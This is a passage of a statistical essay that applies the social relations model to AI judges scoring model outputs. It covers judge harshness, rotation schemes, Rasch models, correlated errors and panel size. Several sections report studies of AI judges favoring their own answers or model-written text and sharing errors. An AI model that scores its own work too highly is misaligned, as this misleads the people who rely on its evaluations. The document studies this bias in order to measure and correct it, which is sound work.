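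Some of the perceiver effect seems to come from guesswork. Kenny (2021) reports that it explains 32 percent of the variance in first impressions, 28 percent after a short acquaintance and 22 percent when the rater knows the target very well. It is also larger for traits that are hard to observe. A rater who has seen little of someone presumably relies on a general idea of what people are like.

Perceiver effects are fairly stable. In one study, measurements a year apart correlated at 0.69, and over shorter periods the correlation can reach 0.80 once the raters know their targets. Relationship effects tend to be less stable. Kenny cites an average stability of 0.27 in three studies of first impressions, and 0.28 over nearly six months among people who knew each other fairly well. When people met for an hour on four days in a row, the day-to-day stability of relationship effects was 0.76, compared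 with 0.98 for target effects.

A perceiver effect that is stable within one group carries over only partly to other groups. When people rated their family, friends and coworkers, their perceiver effects correlated at about 0.51 from one group to another. An unpublished study found a correlation of 0.56 between how people rated other people and how they rated dogs. So part of the effect is general to the rater, part reflects how much the rater likes the particular group, and some may be passing mood. It is hard to predict who will be lenient. Women, securely attached people and people who are not narcissistic or depressed tend to rate others a little higher, but none of these correlations exceeds 0.20.

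### Components or raw ratings

A componential analysis splits ratings into parts before analyzing them. Correlating the raw ratings is simpler, but a raw correlation can mix several things. For example, Greguras and colleagues note that research on whether employees see themselves as others see them usually compares self-ratings with the average rating from peers. That average contains the employee's reputation, but also the peers' leniency, their particular relationships with the employee, and error.

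Mixing the two kinds of reciprocity can even hide an effect completely. Kenny notes that in romantic settings, people whom many others desire tend to be choosy, so generalized reciprocity is negative. Suppose it is −0.4 at a speed-dating event and dyadic reciprocity is +0.4. Suppose also that perceiver and target variance each make up a quarter of the total, and relationship variance makes up the other half. The raw correlation between two daters' ratings of each other includes the covariance between perceiver and target effects twice, once for each person, so it is 2 × (−0.1) + 0.2, which is zero. A researcher who looked only at this correlation would miss that special interest in someone is often mutual.

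Real data show similar differences between levels. In a 1989 study by Park and Flink, seeing someone as friendly correlated with liking that person at 0.80 at the level of the pair, but only 0.26 at the level of the target. For dominance, which here mostly meant being outgoing, the correlation with liking was 0.53 for the pair and 0.75 for the target. A single raw correlation would have mixed the two levels and obscured these differences.

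The case for noncomponential analysis is that people act on their whole opinion. A manager who wants to know whether a team will accept someone as its leader needs the team's actual ratings, whichever components produced them. Components also depend on the comparison group. If a rater joins a more generous group, that rater's perceiver effect falls even though the rater's standards have not changed. Some questions concern only one rater and one target. Idiographic accuracy, a term in Kenny's *Glossary*, is how closely one person's ratings of another follow the truth, usually across many traits, and measuring it doesn't require a round robin.

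Yet this kind of accuracy also mixes two things. Most people are more polite than violent, so a rater who describes the average person will look accurate about almost anyone. Researchers therefore separate accuracy about people in general from accuracy about the particular target, which is another way of splitting scores into components. Raw scores are enough to tell which model a leaderboard will put first, but explaining why it came first requires splitting them.

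### From acquaintances to unsigned texts

Much of what happens between pairs of people depends on their meeting. Among well-acquainted people, dyadic reciprocity for liking averages about 0.52. Mimicry may be one mechanism. In a 2018 study by Salazar Kämpf and colleagues, strangers talked one-on-one for five minutes, and observers rated how much each person mimicked the other. Mimicry was highly mutual, with a correlation of 0.75, and the more a partner had mimicked them, the more people liked that partner.

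An AI judge usually reads an unsigned text, and the author can't adjust it for each judge. The human figures for reciprocity in liking and the large relationship shares among friends and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to AI judges. Blind peer grading is a better comparison, although students in the same course may still recognize each other's work.

Relationship variance can arise even when raters have never met the people they rate. Hehman et al. (2017) analyzed about 700,000 ratings of faces and found that much of the variance belonged to particular combinations of rater and face. People differ in which strangers' faces they find trustworthy, and AI judges could differ in the same way over which texts they find convincing.

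## Judge harshness and the perceiver effect

Among people, the perceiver effect typically accounts for a fifth or slightly less of the variance in ratings. It is easier to measure in AI judges, because a researcher can send every text to every judge. In most studies that do this, the judges did not write the texts, so plain averages give the perceiver effects without correction.

### How much AI judges differ

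The most detailed measurements come from essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers, three times each. The study was preregistered, meaning that Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The essays already had human scores on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000. Six of the 12 judges compare with those scores as follows:

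| Judge | Average score minus human average | Perceiver effect | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +118 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | +65 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | +32 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −59 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | −60 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −101 | 0.53 |

The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on the same essays. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly equal, because a correlation does not change when a judge adds a constant to every score or subtracts one. Someone who chose a judge by its correlation would not see the gap.

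The perceiver effects are 88 points higher than the differences from the human average, because the average AI judge scored 88 points below the humans. A grid of AI judges can't show those 88 points. It would make half of the 12 judges look lenient, although 11 of them scored below the human average. Detecting harshness that all the judges share requires an external anchor. (The anchor here is a rough one, since the human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays.)

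In a second collection, of essays in English, two trained people scored every essay. In each of four sets of essays, the two people's averages differed by 1 percent of the scale or less, while those of the most lenient and harshest of 11 AI judges differed by 15 to 33 percent. The extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the AI judges. The AI judges had a written scoring guide but no training in how to apply it, which may explain much of the difference.

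In the Brazilian data, harshness accounted for 16.7 percent of the variance in scores. Differences between essays and between essay topics made up 60.2 percent, judges' particular reactions to essays and topics 15.3 percent, and variation between repeated gradings 7.8 percent.

The judge's share was twice as large in *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026). Seven models from different developers read managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls and scored them on 13 qualities, such as sentiment and clarity. On average, 34.4 percent of the variance came from the text, 33.4 percent from the model and 32.2 percent from the residual, which combines a model's particular reaction to a text with error.

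These averages hide large differences between measures. The text accounted for 74 percent of the variance in sentiment, but only 4 percent of the variance in a seemingly mechanical measure, the number of specific items (such as names, dates and sums of money) divided by the number of words. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also disagreed widely about the length of the text, which DeepSeek's model estimated by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. A precise scoring rule therefore does not guarantee that judges will score at the same level.

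Judges can differ in harshness and still agree almost perfectly on ranking. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had 34 models rate the likability of 12 fictional students from 1 to 7. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09, but their agreement on the students' order was 0.948 on Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. The students' profiles ranged by design from warm and considerate to aggressive and entitled, so their order was easier to agree on than the order of answers from several leading models would be.

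### Whether harshness belongs to the model

A judge's average score hardly changes when it repeats its ratings. In the essay audit, changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Other changes affect harshness much more. When Sunkavalli reworded the English scoring guide, the rank correlation between the judges' harshness before and after was only 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the Portuguese guide. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones shifted some judges by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. In the two grids of Zhu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of five judges on MT-Bench but gave lower scores than the panel average on MindEval, a test of mental health support.

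A new version of a model can also be much harsher or more lenient than the previous one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. A perceiver effect therefore describes one version of a model on one task with one set of instructions.

### When harshness cancels out

Suppose model X's answers deserve a 7 and model Y's deserve a 6. One of two judges adds a point to every score, and the other subtracts a point.

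| Judge | Model X (deserves 7) | Model Y (deserves 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 8 | 7 |
| Harsh judge | 6 | 5 |

If both judges score both models, X averages 7 and Y averages 6. Either judge alone would also put X one point ahead. But if the harsh judge scores only X and the lenient judge only Y, Y wins 7 to 6. The choice of judge also affects results against a fixed pass mark. If the mark is 6.5, both models pass under the lenient judge and fail under the harsh one.

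Different judges can end up scoring different models without anyone noticing. A developer might score last year's model with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the essay results carried over, the new model would score 13 percent of the scale lower even if the two models were equally good. Sunkavalli found that scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge was enough to detect four of five such changes reliably, while the smallest, of 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

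In a round robin without self cells, harshness cancels only partly, because each model is rated by every judge except itself. In del Campo and colleagues' grid of spacecraft plans, GPT-5's drafts and Gemini 2.5 Pro's had nearly the same average without the self cells, 16.23 and 16.17. Of the two, only Gemini 2.5 Pro's average includes the low scores given by GPT-5, the harshest judge. The corrected target effects put Gemini 2.5 Pro about 1.3 points ahead.

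Boustanifar and Mansouri measure the difference between relative and absolute uses with two reliability coefficients for the average of their seven models:

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}/7}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}/7 + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}/7}$$

*G* measures how reliably the average ranks the texts. It leaves out judge variance because the same seven judges rated every text. Φ measures how reliable the level of the average is. It treats the seven judges as a sample from a larger population, so judge variance counts as error. Across the 13 measures, *G* averaged 0.84 and Φ averaged 0.72. The gap was wider for uncertainty, where *G* was 0.90 and Φ was 0.65. Seven other models would probably rank the calls similarly on uncertainty, but might well score all of them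 higher or lower.

Boustanifar and Mansouri chose inexpensive models in November 2025. They later repeated three measures on 250 calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between scores from the two developers' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specific-item ratio and hardly changed for sentiment, where it was already above 0.9. Correlations don't measure differences in harshness, so these results don't show whether the newer models' score levels are any closer to each other.

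The essay audit illustrates the problem with a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56 percent of all the Brazilian essays passed by the human scores but failed by Nova Lite's. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the judge's average offset and removed it from the other scores. Wrongful fails dropped to 10 percent, but 16 percent of essays now passed despite failing by the human scores. Removing the average offset does not correct disagreements over particular essays.

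Sunkavalli also tested whether harshness affects which judge looks best. The test involved ranking the judges by their agreement with human scores, using a statistic that, unlike a correlation, harshness can lower. Sunkavalli used half of the essays to estimate each judge's harshness and the other half to compare the rankings before and after removing it. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107.

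The audit did not show that harshness changes the ranking of judges. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the test could detect only reversals larger than about 0.11, and the best and worst judges on the full set of essays were 0.20 apart.

### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score everything makes harshness cancel, but it multiplies the cost by the number of judges. CyclicJudge, the method of Zhu and colleagues, avoids this by rotating the judges. It starts from a model of the scores that one contestant receives. For question $q$, answer $t$ to that question and judge $k$,

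$$y_{qtk} = \mu + u_q + v_{qt} + c_k + e_{qtk}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score the whole panel would give, $u_q$ the effect of the question and $v_{qt}$ the effect of the particular answer, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. The judge's offset from the panel average is $c_k$, and $e_{qtk}$ is everything else. With $n$ questions, $m$ answers to each and $K$ judges drawn at random from a panel of $P$, the variance of the contestant's average score is

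$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{K}\cdot\frac{P-K}{P-1}$$

The last term contains neither $n$ nor $m$, so adding questions or answers does not reduce it. On MT-Bench, with one judge and one answer per question, this term made up more than 94 percent of the variance for every contestant.

The rotation removes this term in a few steps:

1. Shuffle the questions, so that the order of judges does not line up with the order of topics.
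2. Have the contestant write a new answer for each judging call in the budget.
3. Give the first answer to the first judge, the second to the second judge and so on, returning to the first judge after the last.
4. Continue the same rotation from one question to the next, then average all the scores.

With 80 questions, five judges and one answer per question, each judge scores 16 answers. The judges' offsets cancel exactly, and the evaluation needs no more calls than a single-judge evaluation.

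With five calls per question, all five judges can score the same answer, or a randomly chosen judge can score each of five answers. The next table omits the question term, which is the same for all the strategies, and gives the remaining variance multiplied by the number of calls. The figures for GPT-5.2 follow from the variances Zhu and colleagues report. The last column shows how often the leading model on MT-Bench differed from the full panel's choice.

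| Strategy | Remaining variance × calls | For GPT-5.2 | Wrong leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | – | – | 51% |
| Random judge for each answer | $\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2$ | 0.98 | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | $5\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2$ | 0.94 | 27% |
| Rotation | $\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2$ | 0.64 | 20% |

Across the five contestants, rotation reduced this variance by 27 to 40 percent compared with random judges. At 50 calls per question, rotation picked the wrong leader 0.2 percent of the time, while a single judge was wrong about half the time. On MindEval, where answers varied less, all three multi-judge strategies found the right leader every time.

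"Right" here means matching the full panel, so any bias that the panel shares remains. Because Zhu and colleagues estimate $c_k$ separately for each contestant, it combines the judge's harshness with its relationship effect toward that contestant, and with self-favoritism if the judge is the contestant. Rotation gives these effects the same weight as a full panel would, but doesn't remove them. In a panel of five, a model that gives itself one undeserved point still gains a fifth of a point.

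### Harshness and spread

Judges can also differ in how much of the scale they use. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, the standard deviation of a model's ratings ranged from 1.10 to 2.41 points. On MT-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B's average scores for the five models lay within 0.15 points of each other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's spanned 2.69 points. A panel average therefore follows Claude's ranking much more closely than Qwen's, even though it weights both judges equally.

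The spread and harshness of a judge's ratings can change separately. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, had GPT-5-mini rate the chief executives of large American companies from 1 to 5. Rating five executives at once instead of one at a time widened the spread without making the model harsher, as the average rose by about 0.2 points.

Errors in human scores can make AI judges seem to compress the scale more than they do. On average, the AI judges in the essay audit scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is chance, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that a person marked too low. To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one person's scores and compared the AI judges' scores with another person's. The compression persisted in two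 sets of essays, disappeared in a third and reversed in the fourth.

The additive model doesn't account for differences in how widely judges spread their ratings, and these differences can look like self-favoritism. Suppose four models deserve ratings of 8, 6, 5 and 5, and none of them favors itself. Model A doubles each rating's distance from 6, while the other three judges give each model the rating it deserves.

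| Judge | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **10** | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 8 | **6** | 5 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 6 | **5** | 5 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 5 | **5** |

Without the self cells, the grand mean is 5.83. The usual formulas give A a perceiver effect of −0.5 and a target effect of 2, so they predict that A will give itself 7.33. It gives itself 10, so its self term is 2.67. Most of this comes from A doubling its own lead. The rest comes from A exaggerating the faults of the weaker models, which makes A look harsher than it is. If D were the judge that doubled the distances, it would give itself a 4 and have a self term of −1.33, which would look like modesty.

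### Allowing for spread

The ordinary social relations model presumes that its effects vary equally for all perceivers and all targets, as Kenny, Goldring and Jung (2022), in *The Extended Social Relations Model*, point out. Their extension drops this assumption. Kenny and Goldring, in *Studying Disagreement in the Perception of Others*, explain that a perceiver can distinguish strongly between targets in two ways. Sensitivity is how strongly the perceiver's ratings follow the target effects. Differentiation is the standard deviation of the perceiver's relationship effects, so it measures how much the perceiver's views depart from everyone else's. As an equation,

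$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + s_i b_j + r_{ij}$$

where $s_i$ is judge $i$'s sensitivity and the spread of $r_{ij}$ can differ from judge to judge. In the example above, A has twice the sensitivity of the others, so with the true effects the equation predicts the 10 exactly.

Kenny and Goldring illustrated the model with ratings of 40 celebrities by 160 students. Students with high sensitivity tended to have high differentiation, which fits the familiar finding that some people use more of a scale than others. Carlson et al. (2023) also found consistent differences in how much people distinguish between others. The extended model has no complete statistical solution yet, so Kenny and Goldring estimate sensitivity with simple slopes.

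The same approach gives a rough check on two suspicious self-ratings in the grids of Zhu and colleagues. For each judge, one can fit a line that predicts its scores for the other four models from the remaining judges' average scores, then extend the line to predict the judge's score for its own answers.

| Judge and benchmark | Slope | Score for itself | Excess if the slope were 1 | Excess with the fitted slope |
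|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench | 0.09 | 8.02 | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MindEval | 1.18 | 4.84 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

A narrow spread could explain most of Qwen's apparent self-favoritism, while a wide spread explains only about a tenth of Claude's. Each line is fitted to only four points, and Qwen's extends well below them, so the exact figures are uncertain. Qwen's score for itself is still too high, whether or not Qwen treats its own answers differently.

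### Rasch-type models

Rating-scale models in the tradition of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch address a different weakness of the additive model. Scores have a top and a bottom, and the step from 4 to 5 may be harder to earn than the step from 3 to 4. The many-facet Rasch model therefore predicts the odds of each step instead of the score itself:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_j - \alpha_i - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

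In this equation, $\theta_j$ is the quality of text $j$, $\alpha_i$ the severity of judge $i$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of criterion $d$ and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching score $k$ from the one below, all measured in logits (units of log odds). With a pass-or-fail score, a judge who is one logit harsher lowers a 50 percent chance of passing to 27 percent, but a 95 percent chance only to 87 percent. In an additive model, the smaller gap near the top would be counted as a relationship effect.

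Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to place nine AI judges on a hate speech scale that people had calibrated. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. They also differed from each other, with GPT-5.4 at −0.18 logits and Llama 3.3 70B at −1.27. For the same comment and question, Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's.

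The model also shows whether the steps of a scale work as intended. On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds $\tau_k$ were out of order, so the five answers did not form a proper scale for the AI judges. Agreement alone would not have exposed this problem, because the judges still agreed well on the violence question. In the Rasch tradition, the remedy is to change the questionnaire, for example by merging answers, rather than adding terms until the model fits.

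That principle limits how the model can handle spread. In the equation above, judges differ only in severity, so a judge that stretches the scale fits badly. Giving each judge its own slope would accommodate this, but the model would no longer be a Rasch model. Plain averages may be enough to order judges by harshness on a complete grid. Sunkavalli found that they gave the same order as Rasch models, even though the Rasch model fitted the essay scores poorly.

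Judges' disagreements still follow a pattern after severity is removed. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the scores that people and 17 small AI judges gave 1,600 news summaries on four criteria, then measured how far the actual scores were from the predicted ones. The people and the AI judges departed from their models' predictions on largely different summaries, with a correlation of only 0.145. The AI judges' scores were especially hard to predict for consistency (whether a summary is faithful to its source), while the people's were hardest to predict for coherence.

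## Output quality and the target effect

Ranking outputs by target effect, the column average with harshness removed, may not rank them by quality. The effect reflects only agreement among judges, and the ratings look the same whether judges agree because an output is good or because they all make the same mistake about it.

### An error that every judge shares

Suppose model $j$'s outputs have a true quality $q_j$, measured from the average, and every judge misjudges them by the same amount $s_j$. Then

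$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + q_j + s_j + r_{ij} + e_{ij}, \qquad b_j = q_j + s_j$$

Quality $q_j$ and shared error $s_j$ enter the ratings only as a sum. Adding a point to $q_j$ and subtracting it from $s_j$ leaves every rating unchanged, so no calculation on the grid can separate them. Adding judges averages out the relationship effects and the random error, but it doesn't reduce $s_j$.

For example, four models might deserve ratings of 8, 7, 6 and 5, but the third writes long answers and every judge adds three points for length. The judges all give 8, 7, 9 and 5, so the third model ranks first. Relationship variance is zero and target variance is large, which would count as strong consensus in a study of people. The ratings would be the same if the third model deserved a 9.

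A shared error does not affect the ranking if it is the same for every author. If judges overrate all model-written text by one point, that point goes into the average $m$. What matters is how much $s_j$ differs between authors. If those differences are unrelated to quality, the correlation between target effects and quality is

$$\text{corr}(b, q) = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2}}$$

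The squared correlation between the target effect and output quality is the share of target variance that reflects quality. If the better models also write in the style that judges like, the correlation can be close to 1 even when the judges exaggerate the gaps between models.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Errors can cause trouble without being identical. Suppose each judge's error on an item has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have a correlation of $\varphi$. The average error of $k$ judges then has variance

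$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\varphi\right]$$

If the errors are independent, $\varphi$ is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as the panel grows. Otherwise it never falls below $\varphi\sigma^2$, which is the variance of the shared error. An effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate. Setting the expression above equal to $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$ gives

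$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same average correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6.

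The results were similar on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes of nine judges | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

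Finding the best judge requires correct labels, so the last column is not a practical alternative when there are none.

In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such item. When the nine agreed on a label, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

Mixing developers did not help much. Error correlations were about 0.44 between models from the same developer and averaged 0.39 between models from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The seven judges left after keeping only the best from each developer were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

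Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 votes.

A more important limit for leaderboards is that these errors concern single items, while a target effect averages over many outputs. Shared mistakes that favor different authors on different questions largely cancel, so they distort a ranking only if they keep favoring the same authors.

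### A shared taste for model-written text

A shared taste can have this effect. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models recommend one of two products from a marketplace. Both advertisements described the same product, but a person wrote one and a model wrote the other from a plain list of features. Each model saw every pair in both orders. Research assistants also compared the descriptions without knowing who had written them.

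Laurito and colleagues count a preference as bias only where the models favor model-written text more often than people do, because the models might write better advertisements. Both advertisements also describe the same product, so a preference for one style is little help to a buyer deciding which product to choose.

The final version of the study appeared in 2025 and used the same five models as writers and choosers. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reports its results from the published data. On 109 products, models chose the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people did. Every model chose GPT-4's descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people did so 36 percent of the time. (Żatuchin's re-analysis found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.)

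If every author in a grid is a model, a uniform preference for model-written text cancels out. The 2024 data suggest that the preference isn't uniform. People chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 29 percent of the time and GPT-4's 28 percent. The eight models given the same choices picked GPT-3.5's descriptions 67 percent of the time on average and GPT-4's 83 percent, and all eight picked GPT-4's more often. In a grid, GPT-4 would have had a clearly higher target effect than GPT-3.5, even though people chose their descriptions at nearly the same rate.

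The human data in this comparison are weak because they consist of a few hundred choices by research assistants, who could also say they had no preference. A gap between models and people also does not always indicate a mistake by the models. For abstracts of scientific papers, people chose GPT-4's version 60 percent of the time, so the models' preference for it may partly reflect better writing.

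### Peer scores and correct answers

Questions with known answers allow a measure of quality that does not depend on anyone's taste. On TruthfulQA, Margalit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between peer scores and accuracy, which implies that about 82 percent of the variance in peer scores is shared with accuracy. On 611 school mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.87, but this figure is less certain because most models scored near the top.

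These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to open-ended work. Both benchmarks are public, so the judges' training data may have included the answers, which would let them rely less on style. For the questions that the models wrote, one of the researchers rated a sample of 540 answers, and the correlation between those ratings and the average peer score was only 0.52. Part of the drop is expected, because scores for single answers are noisier than a model's average over hundreds of answers, and one person's ratings also contain errors.

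The hand check also found eleven answers that accepted a false premise about a conference, an error the judges likely shared. The judges came from the same 12 models that had written the answers, and they had no web access while judging. A judge that had accepted the premise in its own answer was unlikely to mark another model down for it.

Changing what the judges see can expose some shared errors without an anchor. Margalit and colleagues repeated the judging under three conditions: names hidden and answers shuffled, names visible and answers shuffled, and names hidden and answers in a fixed order. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. The model in the first position scored 0.39 points higher with a fixed order than with shuffling. In any single condition, these effects would have been part of the target effects.

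Hiding a model's name leaves its style in place, so the test reveals only errors that change when the name is hidden. If all the judges rate long answers higher, they will do so with or without names.

Most models gave their own answers higher scores than their peers did, and Margalit and colleagues leave these self-scores out of the ranking. This slightly favors harsh judges, because their low scores count toward every other model's result but not their own. Models with higher peer scores tended to be harsher judges, with a correlation of −0.69, but correcting for severity moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

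### Human votes

Where there is no answer key, people's preferences can serve as the reference point. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their own request and vote for one. Three inexpensive judges from different developers all made a clear choice on 2,351 comparisons. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8 percent of these, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements had been independent.

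Voters' mistakes could also produce this seemingly strong evidence of shared error among the judges. Suppose the judges were perfect and 15 percent of voters chose the worse answer. All three judges would then disagree with the voter 15 percent of the time, while a calculation assuming independent errors would give only 0.3 percent. Han and Kim point out that one vote per comparison is not enough to distinguish shared bias among judges from noise among voters.

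Averaging over many votes removes much of this noise. Voters had a clear overall preference in 23 pairings of contestants. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 of them and missed the same one, so they shared few errors in the overall preferences that matter for a ranking. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairings and matched the voters on only seven, possibly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

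Human votes also reflect the voters' taste. The rank correlation with the voters' ranking was 0.67 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.89 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus may be a worse judge for this purpose, or it may give more weight to correctness than casual users do. The votes are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Votes therefore help to detect tastes that AI judges share and people don't, but they are noisy and reflect any biases people have. A few human labels can be combined with many AI judgments to correct the judge's bias. However, Han and Kim cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that this reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half when the judge is no more accurate than the models it evaluates.

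### When a judge is right about its own work

If the judges can be wrong together, a model that disagrees with them in its own favor may be right. Suppose every other judge underrates model $j$ by one point, so that $s_j = -1$, while model $j$ judges its own work correctly and all other effects are zero except leniency and quality. It gives itself $m + a_j + q_j$, but the grid predicts $m + a_j + q_j + s_j$. The difference is

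$$(m + a_j + q_j) - (m + a_j + q_j + s_j) = -s_j = 1$$

A model can have a positive self term, and so count as favoring itself, even though its rating of its own output is accurate. This could easily happen to the strongest model in a grid. If it is the only one that can solve a hard problem, the other judges may mark down its correct solution.

Conversely, if every judge, including model $j$, overrates model $j$'s work by one point, the error cancels out of the self term, and the grid doesn't show that the model rates itself too highly.

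*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate warranted self-preference from harmful self-preference. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. Models that were better at the tasks chose their own answers more often, but they were also better judges.

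Two of their measures cover only the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. The first is how often a judge's own answer was correct when the judge preferred it. On the mathematics problems, this was 97 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 95 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. The second is how often a judge preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong. For Qwen2.5-72B, this was 86 percent.

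The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker one is right. For example, of 100 questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, a strong judge might get 95 right and choose its own answer on all 95. If it also chooses its own answer on four of the five it gets wrong, then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, or 96 percent, even though it votes for itself 80 percent of the time when it is wrong.

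Mostly correct votes may be good enough for ranking models over many questions, but the second figure matters more for catching a model's own mistakes. The strong models did worse on that measure.

Checkable answers establish which response is correct, but using them limits the study to tasks that have them. They also don't show which of two correct responses is clearer or more useful, so both measures exclude these cases.

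### Outside judges as the anchor

For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use "gold judgments" from three models that are not contestants: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The method starts with a judge comparing its own answer with a rival's. If $\delta$ is the quality gap between the answers and $\beta$ the judge's bias toward its own, the judge chooses itself with probability $\text{logistic}(\delta + \beta)$, where the logistic function turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would do so with probability $\text{logistic}(\delta)$. The measure of bias is the average difference over many questions:

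$$\text{bias score} = \text{average of }\left[\text{logistic}(\delta + \beta) - \text{logistic}(\delta)\right]$$

A judge's self-preference is the share of comparisons it awards to itself minus the share the gold panel awards to it. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3 percent of comparisons. The gold panel chose Qwen's answers in 54.5 percent, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated them. If Llama's judgments were the baseline instead, Qwen would seem to favor itself slightly, because Llama chose Qwen's answers in 50.0 percent of comparisons.

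The same bias produces a smaller score when the two models are far apart in quality. If $\beta$ is 0.4, the bias raises the judge's win rate from 50 to 60 percent against an equal opponent, but only from 95 to about 97 percent against a much weaker one. Scores for judges that faced different opponents are therefore hard to compare.

To check the panel, Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from a large and a small Llama model. The panel preferred the large model's answer 66 percent of the time, and people preferred it 63 percent of the time. The panel and people agreed on only 74 percent of individual pairs, when choosing at random with the same overall preferences would produce about 54 percent agreement. Their disagreements went in both directions and nearly canceled, which brought the panel's average win rate closer to people's but did not make its verdict on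 any particular pair more reliable.

An outside panel has no answers in the contest, so its members cannot favor themselves. It can still share tastes with the contestants or have tastes they lack. In the algebra above, replacing the other judges in the grid with three outsiders only swaps one $s_j$ for another.

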